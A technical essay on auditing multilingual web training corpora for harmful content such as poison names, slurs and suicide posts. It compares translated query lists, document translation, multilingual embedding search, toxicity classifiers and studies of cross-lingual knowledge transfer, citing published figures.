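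Older names and trade names are easy to overlook because translators usually give the modern term. Texts on the Holocaust may refer to the hydrogen cyanide pesticide used in the Nazi gas chambers only by its trade name, "Zyklon B". An auditor looking for Holocaust denial needs that name, while one looking for chemistry might leave it out to avoid retrieving many pages of history.

Some terms have no English equivalent to translate. Russian speakers use "укроп", the word for dill, as a slur for Ukrainians, and a translator working from an English slur list would have no reason to include it. Searching for the word also returns recipes, so the query needs a second word. Such terms have to come from people who follow how the language is used. Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024) took the Korean search terms for *Harmful Suicide Content Detection* from earlier Korean research and the guidelines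 of a Korean monitoring group. Even with these terms, only a small fraction of the posts they collected were harmful.

Claims are harder to search for than names because people can word them in many ways. Altemir Marinas and colleagues had ChatGPT write a list of English misinformation phrases, including "vaccines cause autism". Their phrase query returned pages that make the claim, but also pages that refute it or ask whether it is true. A German page could word the claim as "Impfungen verursachen Autismus", "Autismus durch Impfen" or in many other ways. Searching for one translated sentence would therefore miss most German pages that make the claim and still return pages that refute it.

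Translation is weakest for languages with little text to train a translation model on. *MultiSynt/MT* (Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues, 2026) translated a large English corpus into 36 European languages, but had to use different models for Basque, Irish, Icelandic, Maltese and Albanian because the main collection of small models had nothing comparable for them. The options are worse for most of the languages in FineWeb2. People writing about chemistry in these languages may use the French, English or Russian name for a compound, so it makes sense to run the French, English and Russian query lists over these languages' partitions as well.

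A low count in a language like Kabyle is hard to interpret. A search of the Apertus index for the 22 obscene Kabyle terms returned about 100 hits, which could mean that the Kabyle text is clean, that there is very little of it, or that its writers spell the words differently.

### Translators that refuse or soften the text

Translation programs can also remove the very words an auditor needs. Park and colleagues had GPT-4 translate 452 Korean posts from suicide-related searches and forums into English, then examined the translations of the 111 most dangerous ones. They found these errors:

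| Error | Cases |
|---|---|
| Drug names mistranslated, often as a general term | 15 |
| Misread abbreviations | 12 |
| Misread slang for suicide or self-harm | 3 |

GPT-4 translated one drug's name as "SleepingPill", so an English search for the drug would miss the post. It translated an abbreviated request for a suicide partner as a request for someone to do "delivery and sales", and a slang term for self-harm as "blood donation". The researchers explain that people use such abbreviations to get past moderators, so GPT-4 may be especially likely to mistranslate the most dangerous posts. If each error was in a different post, 27% of the 111 posts were affected.

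An overall quality score doesn't reveal this problem, because a translated sentence can keep most of its meaning while losing the one word that matters for a search. GPT-4 gave its own translations an average of about 79 out of 100, which corresponds to keeping most of the meaning, though grading its own work may have raised the score.

GPT-4 refused outright in only two cases, one requesting help with suicide or self-harm and the other containing sexual content. In both, it produced text unrelated to the original. An automatic pipeline could store this text as a translation, so an auditor should check for outputs that are unusually short or look like refusals. These rates may no longer hold because newer models have different rules and better Korean, but similar errors could also occur when a model translates a query list.

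### Translating the corpus instead

Instead of query translation, an auditor can use document translation, which means translating the corpus into English and searching it with an English list. The translation program uses the surrounding sentence to translate each word, so it can distinguish the German "Gift" (poison) from the English word "gift". It also replaces inflected forms and compounds with ordinary English words. The English list still needs synonyms because the program may translate the name of the same chemical as "hydrogen cyanide" on one page and "prussic acid" on another.

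Query translation keeps the original text and can use several translations of the same term. Some search engines weight each translation by how likely it is. For an English term e and a document d, they calculate:

count(e, d) = Σ_f P(f | e) × count(f, d)

Here f runs over the possible translations, P(f | e) is the probability that e translates as f, and count(f, d) is how often f occurs in the document. If "Blausäure" has a probability of 0.6 and "Cyanwasserstoff" 0.3, a page with three mentions of the first and one of the second gets a weighted count of 2.1. The weights help rank results, but an auditor who wants every relevant page should search for all the translations and keep every match.

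Researchers have compared the two approaches for decades. MATERIAL, a programme that the US intelligence agencies' research arm IARPA began in 2017, is especially relevant because it tested English queries on text and speech in low-resource languages such as Swahili, Somali and Pashto. A query could come with a hint about the intended meaning, which addressed the problem of terms without context. The programme scored systems roughly as follows:

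score = 1 − (P_miss + β × P_false)

P_miss is the share of relevant documents that a system missed, so it equals one minus recall. P_false is the share of irrelevant documents that it returned, and β sets how heavily P_false counts. The score suits an audit well because every missed document lowers it. The results are now mostly of historical interest because translation has improved so much.

NeuCLIR, a more recent series of tests from 2022 to 2024, used English queries to search about ten million news articles in Chinese, Persian and Russian. NeuCLIRBench combines the three years and includes English machine translations of all the articles, so researchers can compare both approaches on the same collection. Its main measure covers only the first 20 results, so a system can score well while missing most of the relevant articles. The queries also come with a description of what the searcher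 wants, which a bare list of names lacks.

In 2020, Shadi Saleh and Pavel Pecina compared query translation with document translation on English medical web pages, using queries in several European languages, and query translation generally did better. For chemical names, an auditor should therefore start with a translated list, which also takes little computation to run. Document translation should help most with claims, which can be worded in too many ways to list.

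The cost of translation can be estimated from the work of Idahl and colleagues, who translated 155 million English documents with two language models, one into 16 languages and the other into five of the same 16. This produced about 3.3 billion translated documents and took 3.1 million hours on A100 graphics processors, or roughly 950 hours per million documents. At that rate, translating FineWeb2's 5 billion documents would take about 4.8 million hours and cost around $7 million at $1.50 an hour. The whole Apertus indexing project used about 31,000 processor hours, on newer hardware.

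Smaller models would need much less compute. Idahl and colleagues also translated the corpus into all 36 languages with models of 75 to 230 million parameters, compared with 9 and 72 billion for the two language models. Native speakers of seven languages rated one family of these small models about as highly as general-purpose language models, but below the better of the two translation models. Each language had only one rater, who read ten documents and mainly judged fluency, so the ratings are weak evidence of whether rare chemical names survived translation.

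An auditor may not need to translate everything herself. Idahl and colleagues mention FineTranslations, a corpus that other researchers made by translating text in more than 500 languages into English. She could search it with an English query list and trace the matches back to the original texts, though she would miss names that the translation had softened or garbled.

### Translated benchmark questions in training data

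Developers face a similar search problem when they remove test questions from training data, since a model that has already seen the questions gets inflated scores. For a newer version of the Swiss model, described in *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the developers searched the fine-tuning data (the examples used to adapt a trained model) for runs of words that also appear in any of 595 benchmarks, then checked the matches by hand.

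Most of the real matches were in multilingual datasets. The search flagged 9,114 examples in one such dataset, PangeaInstruct. The developers read 100 of these at random and judged about 71% to be genuine translations of benchmark questions, which implies a total of about 6,500, or between 5,600 and 7,200 given the sample size. In another multilingual dataset, EuroBlocks, almost all the flagged examples were unrelated to any benchmark. The same method can therefore have very different precision on different datasets, so reading results from only one dataset isn't enough.

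Matching exact words can find a translated question if the benchmark also exists in that language, or if the question's numbers and formulas stay the same in translation. The second case is similar to searching for a chemical's formula or registry number. The search would probably miss a question that has no numbers or formulas and is translated into a language none of the benchmarks cover. The developers estimated only the precision of their search, so the number of translated questions they missed is unknown.

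### Search agents that choose their own languages

An auditor could also leave the choice of languages to a search agent, a language model that writes its own queries and reads the results. Zeng and colleagues tested whether such agents look beyond English when they need to. Each of their 200 questions requires facts about several unnamed entities, and no single language has usable names for all of them in Wikidata. They define the minimum language cover of a question as:

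τ(R) = min { |L| : every entity in R has a name in at least one language in L }

The researchers kept only questions for which the agent has to search in at least two languages to find every entity. For example, one question involves a church with a usable name in French and a person with a usable name in Serbian, and neither language covers both.

Ten models attempted every question in English, in Chinese and in a third language chosen to fit the question. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with 69.7% correct on average, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did worst, with 33.8%. For each wrong answer, the researchers identified where the search first went wrong:

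| Point of failure | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Stayed in the question's language or English | 5.8% |
| Switched to a language that didn't help | 22.2% |
| Used some of the needed languages but not all | 37.8% |
| Used all of them but didn't find all the evidence | 32.3% |
| Found strong evidence but still gave a wrong answer | 1.9% |

These agents were much more likely to fail by choosing the wrong languages or stopping too early than by searching only in English, which was rarely the cause. Asking in the third language led to fewer incomplete searches but more searches in the wrong language.

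An audit should be easier than answering these questions in one respect, because the auditor knows which languages are in the corpus and can tell the agent to search in each of them. It is harder in another, because an agent looking for every page about a poison, for example, can't stop once it has found a single answer, as it can with these questions.

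## Searching by meaning with multilingual embeddings

To translate a query list, somebody has to know or guess what people call a thing in each language. Multilingual embeddings avoid much of that work by representing texts as vectors, with similar vectors for texts that have similar meanings, whatever their language. A German page that calls hydrogen cyanide only "Blausäure" can therefore match an English query about the poison, even if the auditor has never seen the German word. Each embedding covers a whole sentence or passage, whereas soft matching compares single words.

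### How a model learns to match translations

Developers usually start with a language model already trained on text in many languages, then train it further on pairs of texts that should match, such as a sentence and its translation. Without the further training, the model performs very poorly at searching across languages. Goworek, Macmillan-Scott and Özyiğit (2025), in *What Drives Cross-lingual Ranking?*, tested XLM-R, a model trained on text in 100 languages, on three collections of queries and documents in different languages. Without further training, it placed the right document among the first 100 results for 1.0% to 4.3% of queries. Training on up to 1,000 translated sentences per language pair raised this to between 13.7% and 68.0%, and training on queries paired with relevant documents raised it to between 21.2% and 96.0%.

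The usual training objective is a contrastive loss, which is low when each text is closer to its partner than to the other texts in the same batch. For a batch of K translation pairs (x_i, y_i), it is:

loss = −(1/K) Σ_i log [ e^(s(x_i, y_i)/τ) / Σ_j e^(s(x_i, y_j)/τ) ]

Here s is the cosine between two vectors, and τ, the temperature, controls how heavily the loss weights the closest wrong candidates. Suppose an English sentence has a cosine of 0.7 with its Hindi translation, and cosines of 0.5 and 0.4 with two other Hindi sentences in the batch. If τ is 0.1, the fraction in the formula is e^7 / (e^7 + e^5 + e^4) = 0.84, and the loss for this pair is −log 0.84 = 0.17. Training adjusts the model to raise the first cosine and lower the other two.

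*Task-Conditional Flow Matching for Balanced Multilingual Text Embedding Adaptation* (2026) applies the loss to each batch in both directions, so that each language serves in turn as the starting text. It also leaves out candidates treated as wrong if they are very similar to the starting text, because some of them may be unlabelled correct matches.

Translation pairs are scarce for most languages. *Omnilingual SONAR* (Janeiro, Huguet Cabot et al., 2026) describes how a team at Meta extended an embedding model from 200 languages to 4,200 language varieties. The existing model, acting as a teacher, supplies the vector for a sentence in a language it handles well, and a second model learns to give the translation in a new language nearly the same vector. Before this step, the team trained the 200-language model on artificial near misses, which should help it separate sentences that differ in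 one important detail, such as the name of a chemical.

### How a search runs

Most embedding models accept only a limited length of text, so a program splits each document into passages. The model converts every passage into a vector, which the index stores. When the auditor enters a query, such as "symptoms of hydrogen cyanide poisoning", the same model converts it into a vector. The program computes the cosine similarity between this vector and each passage's vector, and sorts the passages by this score.

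The auditor has to decide how many results to keep. Most search engines show the first 10 or 20, which is enough for someone who wants one good answer. An auditor who wants every relevant passage doesn't know how many there are, so she sets a minimum similarity score and keeps every passage above it.

As with language labels, even a tiny error rate produces many errors in a web corpus. If 0.01% of FineWeb2's 5 billion documents pass the threshold by mistake, the search returns 500,000 irrelevant documents. Reviewers can then practically only read from the top of the ranking, so the order of the results is very important.

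### Why the query's own language ranks first

The order of search results often depends on language as well as meaning. In *LAReQA*, Roy, Constant and colleagues (2020) introduced a distinction between weak and strong alignment. A model has weak alignment if, for any text in one language, the nearest text in another language is the most relevant one in that language. It has strong alignment if all relevant texts are closer than all irrelevant ones, regardless of language. A model with only weak alignment can find the right Hindi passage in a collection of Hindi passages, but in a mixed collection it may rank irrelevant English passages above the right Hindi one.

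The contrastive loss can cause this. In the example above, all the wrong candidates were in Hindi, so the loss never compared the Hindi translation with an irrelevant English sentence. Roy and colleagues tested the effect of different batches by training the same model in four ways. They used questions in 11 languages to search a mixed-language collection in which every question had a correct answer in each language. They scored the results by mean average precision, which is 1 if all the correct answers rank above all the wrong ones.

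| Training data | Score |
|---|---|
| English questions and answers | 0.29 |
| Question and answer in the same language, several languages per batch | 0.23 |
| Question and answer in the same language, one language per batch | 0.52 |
| Question and answer in any combination of languages | 0.66 |

The second model did worst because the correct answers in its training data were all in the question's language, while many of the wrong ones were in other languages, so it learned to treat a different language as a sign of a wrong answer. The fourth model did best, although it was worse than some of the others at finding answers in the question's language.

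Newer models still have this bias, to very different degrees. *SHIFT* (Jang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them on mixed-language collections. One collection, Belebele, has short passages, each in 14 languages. For the four models that *SHIFT* tested with all of these query languages, the table shows what share of the relevant passages in languages other than the query's reached the first 20 results.

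| Query language | multilingual-e5-large | BGE-M3 | llama-nemotron-embed-1b-v2 | gte-Qwen2-1.5B-instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 79.8% | 86.4% | 66.7% | 89.3% |
| Chinese | 19.5% | 81.3% | 57.2% | 86.7% |
| Vietnamese | 55.1% | 82.8% | 42.1% | 62.9% |
| Hindi | 48.2% | 76.4% | 61.1% | 46.6% |

English queries gave the best results on Belebele with every model, which helps an auditor who works in English. But Belebele is an easy test, since it has only 6,832 passages and the relevant ones are direct translations of one another. Speeches from the European Parliament are closer to a real corpus because speakers in the same debate use their own words. When multilingual-e5-large searched these speeches with English queries, its first 20 results included 30.2% of all relevant speeches, but only 9.5% of the relevant speeches in other languages.

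Such figures alone don't prove that language causes the ranking, since a collection may simply have better matches in the query's language. *LANGSAE EDITING* (2026) addresses this by removing the correct passages from the first 20 results and counting the languages of the rest. All the remaining passages are irrelevant, so a surplus in the query's language can't be due to relevance. The paper finds such a surplus for multilingual-e5-large, the model it tests.

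Many search systems add a reranker, a second model that reads the query together with each candidate and reorders the list. Reranking doesn't necessarily help. *All Languages Matter* (2026) reports that rerankers favour English and the query's language, which together supply around 60% of the candidates for one widely used reranker. If an auditor searches in English, both preferences would favour English text.

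*Language Bias in Information Retrieval* (2025) searched one multilingual collection with equivalent queries in 24 European languages. It found more language bias in BM25, a standard formula that ranks documents by the words they share with the query, than in an embedding model. An embedding search can therefore improve on a list of English queries even if it is biased.

### Correcting the ranking

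Jang and colleagues also propose a simple correction. They take passages with known translations and compute the average difference between the vectors of the two versions. For a language L and English, the average over N pairs is:

V_L = (1/N) Σ_i ( z_i^L − z_i^English )

This average captures how vectors change with the language when the meaning stays the same. The program subtracts all or part of it from the vector of every document in language L before indexing. Queries need no change, so the search is as fast as before.

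The correction raised the share of relevant Belebele passages that multilingual-e5-large found in other languages from 19.5% to 80.2% for Chinese queries and from 48.2% to 78.9% for Hindi ones. BGE-M3 had little bias to correct, and its share for Chinese queries rose only from 81.3% to 81.8%. The researchers estimated the vectors from 533,000 passages that Google Translate had translated into 14 languages. All 14 are fairly large languages, so it is unclear how well the method works for a language with only a few hundred translated sentences.

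The correction also depends on language labels, so a mislabeled page gets the wrong correction. This probably does little harm when the page's actual language is closely related to the labeled one.

### One threshold for several languages

Language bias makes it hard to choose a single threshold. The following example uses invented scores for the query "symptoms of hydrogen cyanide poisoning".

| Passage | Language | Relevant | Score |
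|---|---|---|---|
| Symptoms of hydrogen cyanide poisoning | English | yes | 0.87 |
| The same passage | German | yes | 0.83 |
| Carbon monoxide from faulty stoves | English | no | 0.79 |
| The same hydrogen cyanide passage | Hindi | yes | 0.74 |
| Carbon monoxide from faulty stoves | Hindi | no | 0.63 |
| The same hydrogen cyanide passage | Romanised Hindi | yes | 0.61 |

A threshold of 0.80 finds the English and German copies but misses the Hindi one. Lowering it to 0.72 adds the Hindi copy, but also the English passage about stoves. In a real corpus, that change could add millions of irrelevant English pages for every Hindi page gained.

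The model in this example has weak alignment between English and Hindi in Devanagari, since the relevant Hindi passage scores above the irrelevant one. A separate Hindi threshold of 0.70 therefore works. If the language correction raised both Hindi scores by 0.08, a single threshold of 0.80 would work too. Neither remedy recovers the romanised copy, which scores below an irrelevant passage in Devanagari. Romanised Hindi would need its own threshold, and the auditor would need a way to identify the pages written in it.

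To set a threshold for a language, the auditor needs passages in that language that she knows to be relevant or irrelevant. She could translate a few dozen English passages of each kind and compare their scores. Translations may score higher than passages originally written in the language because they follow the English wording, so a threshold based on them could be too strict. Alternatively, she can skip the threshold, rank each language's passages separately, and read from the top until relevant ones become rare. This takes more reading, but it can work even if the model aligns languages only weakly.

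Similarity thresholds don't carry over between models. Scores from multilingual-e5-large, for example, mostly lie between 0.7 and 1 because its developers trained it at a very low temperature. A cosine similarity of 0.75 may therefore mean almost nothing in this model, even though it would suggest a close match in some others.

### Where the vectors themselves are poor

A correction or a separate threshold helps only if the model has captured what a passage means, which is doubtful for many low-resource languages. Janeiro and colleagues report that their model makes one-fifteenth as many errors as earlier ones when matching sentences with their translations in 1,560 languages. An improvement this large also shows how poor the earlier models were. But the test uses Bible verses, often the only translated text in these languages, and a model that matches verses may still fail on chemistry or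 a political slogan. On everyday text in 200 better-documented languages, their model only halved the error rate.

The amount of text in a language doesn't fully predict how well search works. Thakur, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging LLMs for Synthesizing Training Data Across Many Languages*, trained a model to find English Wikipedia passages that answer questions in seven other languages. They counted how often the answer appeared in the first 5,000 tokens of results. The rate was highest for Bengali (77.0%), followed by Telugu (73.5%), and was only 62.2% for Japanese. The questions differed between languages, so easier questions may explain some of the gap. The model is also old by now, but the result is still a reason not to guess a language's recall from its share of the web.

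Romanised text is a problem even for models with little language bias. BGE-M3 did well with Chinese queries in the Belebele test above, but it failed almost completely on Chari and colleagues' romanised Chinese queries. The language correction probably can't fix this, because it can't separate words that romanisation has merged.

An embedding search can also miss a rare name in a long passage. All the models that Goworek and colleagues tested produce a passage's vector by averaging the vectors of its tokens, so a name that takes up five of 512 tokens directly supplies only about 1% of the average. Suppose an invented passage has one sentence about hydrogen cyanide, with a cosine of 0.85 to the query, and nine about gardening, each with a cosine of 0.30. If the ten sentences have cosines of 0.6 with one another, their average has a cosine of only 0.44 with the query. A byte search for the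 name would still find the passage, so it makes sense to search for a list of names alongside the embedding search.

Text beyond the model's length limit has no effect on the vector. Goworek and colleagues cut every document at 512 tokens, which is acceptable in a test where the subject of most documents is clear early on. In an audit, a program should split each document into passages instead. Shorter passages reduce the averaging problem, but they produce more vectors and may separate a name from the sentences that explain it.

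### What the benchmarks leave out

Published scores for embedding models mostly come from collections of tests such as MTEB and its multilingual extension, MMTEB. A high average score on these is weak evidence of how well a model will work in an audit. Only 10 of the 41 datasets in the current English version of MTEB test retrieval, and the rest cover tasks such as clustering, classification and judging how similar two sentences are (*Steering beyond Language*, 2026). MIRACL, a retrieval test in 18 languages, has 106 million passages in its usual setup, but each query and its passages are in the same language. It also scores only the first ten results.

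Goworek and colleagues tested search across languages directly. The table shows how often the right document was among the first 100 results, averaged over all language pairs in each collection.

| Model | CLIRMatrix | mMARCO | Large-Scale CLIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nomic | 82.6% | 88.6% | 98.3% |
| multilingual-E5 | 48.3% | 77.5% | 93.8% |
| LaBSE | 21.4% | 65.2% | 93.5% |
| mmBERT | 6.0% | 12.1% | 30.3% |
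| XLM-R | 1.0% | 1.6% | 4.3% |

These results support using embeddings rather than translating the corpus, since translating the documents into English first changed Nomic's figures by less than five points. The best system on CLIRMatrix still varied by language pair, finding 96.2% of the right documents for English queries and Spanish documents, 94.6% for English and Chinese, and 79.6% for Arabic and Russian.

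The test collections are tiny, however. CLIRMatrix has 9,055 documents in this test, so the first 100 results make up 1.1% of the collection. A model that ranks the right document in the top 1.1% does well on the test, but the same ranking in FineWeb2 would leave an auditor with up to 55 million documents to check.

None of these tests measures whether a search finds every document on a rare subject in a large corpus. That would require a test collection in which all the relevant documents are known, and nobody can read billions of documents to find them. Auditors would also benefit from tests of fine distinctions. *ALEE* (2026) builds such tests for individual languages from minimal pairs, which are texts that differ in only one detail. A similar test for an audit could check whether a model separates two passages that differ only in which poison they name.

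### What it costs

A vector with 1,024 values of two bytes each takes 2,048 bytes, so storing one for each of 5 billion documents takes about 10 terabytes, half the size of FineWeb2's text. Storing one for each of ten passages per document takes about 102 terabytes, five times the size of the text. An average FineWeb2 document is around 4,000 bytes long, so each passage would have roughly 400 bytes, or a few sentences in Latin script, which is short enough to reduce the problem of rare names.

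Computing the vectors costs far less than translating the corpus. Multilingual-e5-large has 560 million parameters and performs about two operations per parameter for each token. If FineWeb2's documents average 1,000 tokens and an A100 graphics processor performs 100 trillion operations per second, embedding the corpus takes about 16,000 processor-hours, or roughly $23,000 at $1.50 an hour. This estimate is rough, but translating the same corpus would take about 300 times as long, based on the earlier estimate of 4.8 million hours.

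Large systems speed up searches with approximate methods that compare the query with only some of the vectors. In tests by Goworek and colleagues, these methods lowered the share of correct documents found, by 0.3 to 3.9 percentage points, and saved no time because the collections were small. They would save a lot of time on billions of vectors, but an auditor can usually wait. A program that reads 102 terabytes at 5 gigabytes per second can compare every vector with a whole list of queries in under six hours, without missing anything through approximation.

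Vectors already exist for some text in twenty languages. FineWeb2-HQ used XLM-RoBERTa, a model of the XLM-R family, to embed FineWeb2 text in these languages and select the better documents. The corpus includes the vectors, one for each stretch of 512 tokens. Searching them directly would probably work poorly, since a model of this kind found at most 4.3% of the right documents in the table above. They are much more useful as input for a classifier.

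### Classifiers that label every document

A classifier scores every document for a fixed category, such as toxic text, so the auditor doesn't write a query. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes how the developers of Apertus did this before training the model. They used XLM-RoBERTa to embed each document, then passed the vector to a small neural network that gave it a toxicity score. They trained a separate network for each of nine languages (English, Chinese, French, German, Italian, Dutch, Polish, Spanish and Portuguese), each on equal numbers of toxic and harmless examples. They then removed the 5% of documents with the highest scores in each language.

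Removing a fixed share of documents from each language avoids having to find one threshold that works for all of them, but it assumes that every language has the same proportion of toxic text. Suppose the share is 5%. If 8% of a language's documents are toxic, even a perfect classifier leaves 3% in the corpus. If only 1% are toxic, at least four out of five documents removed are harmless. An auditor therefore can't use the share removed to estimate how much toxic text a language contained.

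The nine languages don't include Russian, Arabic or Hindi, so the filter covers only three of the six languages used for hydrogen cyanide here. Hernández-Cano and colleagues say they did no quality or toxicity filtering beyond the 20 languages with the most data because the amount of text drops quickly after that. They describe the data for those 20 as free of toxic content, but they list classifiers for only eight of them, besides the one for English. It is unclear what they did for the other twelve. They also didn't apply the filter to FineWeb-Edu, the largest English part of the first training stage, because FineWeb-Edu's developers had already selected it for educational content.

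A toxicity classifier can miss dangerous chemistry in any language. The Apertus classifiers look for bias against groups and for violence or abuse, so they would probably give a low score to a sober chemistry text about a poison. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) show a similar gap in English in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*. They took sentences from Common Crawl and ran two word lists and two classifiers that developers use to filter training data. They then used three safety models made for chatbots to check 257,210 sentences that none of the four filters had flagged. One of these models, Llama Guard, assigned 6.7% of its warnings to weapons capable of mass harm, a category that none of the four filters covers. Nobody checked how many of these warnings were correct.

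Two annotators read a sample of 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that a filter flagged. The researchers had deliberately picked many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so the filters' precision on ordinary text may be higher.

Classifiers can fail badly on text unlike their training examples. Jansen, Tong and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexed by Quality*, trained two classifiers on tweets and got F1 scores of 89% and 91% on other tweets. The same classifiers labelled 74.8% and 78.7% of a gigabyte of web text as harmful, which the researchers rightly considered absurd.

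They then tried an older kind of language model, which predicts each word from the few before it, and trained it only on adult web pages. Perplexity measures how poorly such a model predicts a text of N words:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ_i log p(w_i | preceding words) )

Text that resembles the training pages has low perplexity, so the researchers flagged everything below a threshold, which was 0.49% to 1.01% of the same web sample, depending on the threshold. That share is plausible, but it doesn't show that they flagged the right pages. In addition, the training pages were in English. A model of this kind can't relate "Blausäure" to "hydrogen cyanide", so each language would need its own collection of harmful pages.

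A modern language model can apply some of what it learns from English examples to other languages, but the results are uneven. In *From Specialization to Generalization*, Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, a multilingual model, on about 650,000 examples from 36 English hate-speech datasets. The training greatly improved how well the model classified hate speech in English, but in other languages it generally did worse than the original model given the same instructions. In a set of targeted tests, it did worst in Arabic and Hindi and better in Chinese.

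Edman and colleagues suggest that performance is worse in Arabic and Hindi because of their distinct scripts. This can't be the whole explanation, because Chinese also has its own script. Their other suggestion, that the original model had processed more Chinese text, fits the results better.

The type of error matters more to an auditor than the average score. The trained model was almost perfect on harmless text in every language but poor at recognising slurs, which vary by language. A classifier that labelled everything harmless would also be perfect on harmless text. If an auditor used this model on a Hindi corpus, it might find little hate speech simply because it doesn't recognise Hindi slurs.

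A version trained on less English data, with only 1,000 examples from each dataset, was competitive with the original model at classification and generally did better on the targeted tests. An auditor who builds a classifier from English examples should therefore test it on native examples in each language, including harmful ones, before trusting its counts.

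## Whether models use in one language what they read in another

When a search misses a document, how much that matters depends on what the model learned from it. Developers usually train a model on all the languages in a corpus together, so it may be able to use in English what it learned from German text. Researchers call this cross-lingual transfer, and its strength determines what kind of mistake an English-only audit makes.

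Suppose a fact about a poison appears only on German pages, so an English search of the corpus misses it. If transfer between languages is strong, the model can still output the fact when asked in English, and an auditor who also tests the finished model in English will discover what the search missed. If transfer is weak, the model outputs the fact only when asked in German. English questions then fail to elicit it, and the auditor may take this as confirmation of the search result.

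| Where the text is | Transfer | English search of the corpus | English questions to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| English and German | strong or weak | finds the English pages | get the fact |
| German only | strong | finds nothing | get the fact |
| German only | weak | finds nothing | don't get the fact |

Weak transfer isn't much of a safeguard, because anyone with a translation program can ask in German.

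### Facts recorded in only one language

The second and third rows of the table are hard to test because the test needs facts that a model has read in only one language. In *ECLeKTic*, Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) looked for such facts in Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages in July 2023. Google's Gemini wrote a question about each article and translated it into the other 11 languages, and people checked the results. One question was who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German. Of the 12 Wikipedias, only the German one had an article on the voice actor, Tobias Meister.

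The final set has 384 questions, each in 12 languages. The overall score is the share of all 4,608 versions for which the model answers correctly both in that language and in the language of the article (the source language). The transfer score leaves out questions that the model gets wrong in the source language:

transfer = P( correct in the target language | correct in the source language )

Dividing the overall score by the transfer score gives the share of questions that the model answered correctly in the source language, which is the last column here:

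| Model | Overall | Transfer | Correct in the source language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 41.6% | 65.0% | 64% |
| GPT-4o | 38.8% | 67.0% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.6% | 62.3% | 56% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 34.4% | 60.8% | 57% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.7% | 40.3% | 22% |
| Mistral Nemo | 7.1% | 38.9% | 18% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.8% | 23.5% | 12% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 1.6% | 17.2% | 9% |

In the four large models, about two-thirds of the knowledge in the source language transferred to the target languages. This figure is slightly too high, because the 12 target languages seem to include the source language, where transfer is perfect by definition. Without it, Gemini 2.0 Pro's score would be about 62% and Olmo's about 10%.

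If English is a typical target language, testing the best models only in English would miss more than a third of the one-language facts they can state in the source language. The better models also have more knowledge that does not transfer, in absolute terms. Gemini 2.0 Pro answered correctly in the source language but not in the target language for about 22% of all versions, compared with 8% for Olmo, which had less knowledge to transfer. Tests of seven sizes of Qwen 2.5 show a similar pattern. Above 14 billion parameters, a fivefold increase in size added only about 7 points to the transfer score, while the overall score kept rising.

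Transfer was much better between languages that share a script. It was high among German, English, French, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese and Indonesian, even though Indonesian is unrelated to the others. But the figures for individual language pairs are based on very few questions. Gemini 2.0 Pro's lowest score, 23.5% from Portuguese to Japanese, would correspond to 4 correct answers out of 17, and its perfect score from German to Indonesian is based on at most 16 questions.

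Hindi doesn't fit the pattern. Facts from the Hindi Wikipedia transferred at an average rate of 78.6%, mostly into Chinese and languages in Latin script, while transfer into Hindi averaged 59.6%. One possible reason is that India has a large English-language press, so some of these facts may have appeared in the model's English training data. Goldman and colleagues assume that if a Wikipedia has no article on a subject, there is little text about it in that language. They couldn't check this, because most developers don't publish their training data. Where the assumption is wrong, the results overstate transfer.

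They also gave Gemini 2.0 Flash hints. Telling it to use what it knew from other languages barely raised the transfer score, from 62.3% to 64.4%. Naming the language raised it to 70.0%, and adding the article's title raised it to 75.8%, though a title can reveal the answer, as it would in the Brad Pitt example. When the prompt included the source text, the score was 96.0%. The model therefore has little trouble using a German text in the prompt to answer an English question, but it has trouble retrieving what it read in German during training. An auditor who can't write questions in a language can still retrieve a little more from a model by naming that language in the prompt.

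All eight models date from 2024 or early 2025, so current models may transfer more knowledge between languages. The questions also differ from chemistry questions, because the people who checked them removed any about science or general knowledge.

### Facts that occur in many languages

Textbooks in every major language mention hydrogen cyanide, so a model can learn that it is poisonous in each language without transfer from another. For facts like this, how often the model has read them in each language matters more. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, could count this because they used OLMo, a 7-billion-parameter model whose training corpus, Dolma, is public. They tested it on 1,197 facts, such as the capital of France, in 12 languages. For each fact and language, they used the What's In My Big Data index to count the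 documents that contain both names, such as "France" and "Paris".

Across all languages, the logarithm of this count had a correlation of 0.93 with the chance of a correct answer. Pooling the languages probably raises the figure, because English has both the most documents and the most correct answers. But the same trend appears within single languages. In Russian, for example, the model was nearly always right about facts found in more than 1,000 documents.

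For each language, the researchers then looked for the number of documents that best separated the facts the model knew from those it didn't. The table shows six of the 12 languages.

| Language | Threshold, in documents | Facts classified correctly | Correct answers below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 108 | 82% | 7 |
| French | 19 | 64% | 134 |
| Spanish | 12 | 60% | 169 |
| Russian | 370 | 72% | 330 |
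| Chinese | 502 | 75% | 296 |
| Arabic | 3,485 | 83% | 209 |

The thresholds for French and Spanish are too low to take literally. "France" and "Paris" are spelled the same in English and French, so the French count includes English pages, which is the homograph problem again. The Arabic result is also misleading. The rule probably predicts failure for almost every Arabic fact, and is usually correct because the model gets few of them right. It is correct for 83% of 1,197 facts, so it makes about 200 mistakes, and the 209 correct answers below the threshold account for practically all of them.

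Liu and colleagues attribute most of the correct answers below the threshold to transfer from English. These make up 28% of all the facts in Russian and 17% in Arabic. The shares are best read as upper limits, because a fact below the Arabic threshold can still occur in thousands of Arabic documents, which may be enough to learn it. The correct answers also cluster in subjects with few possible answers, such as continents and religions, where guessing often works. There is some direct evidence of transfer, since the model's internal vectors for these questions were closer to those for the English versions than they were for rare facts it got wrong. The researchers call transfer limited in scale.

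When OLMo could recall a fact in another language, it could almost always recall it in English too. An English test therefore misses very little when the facts are common and the model is mostly English. But the study examined transfer from English to other languages, and an auditor who has missed foreign text is worried about transfer in the opposite direction.

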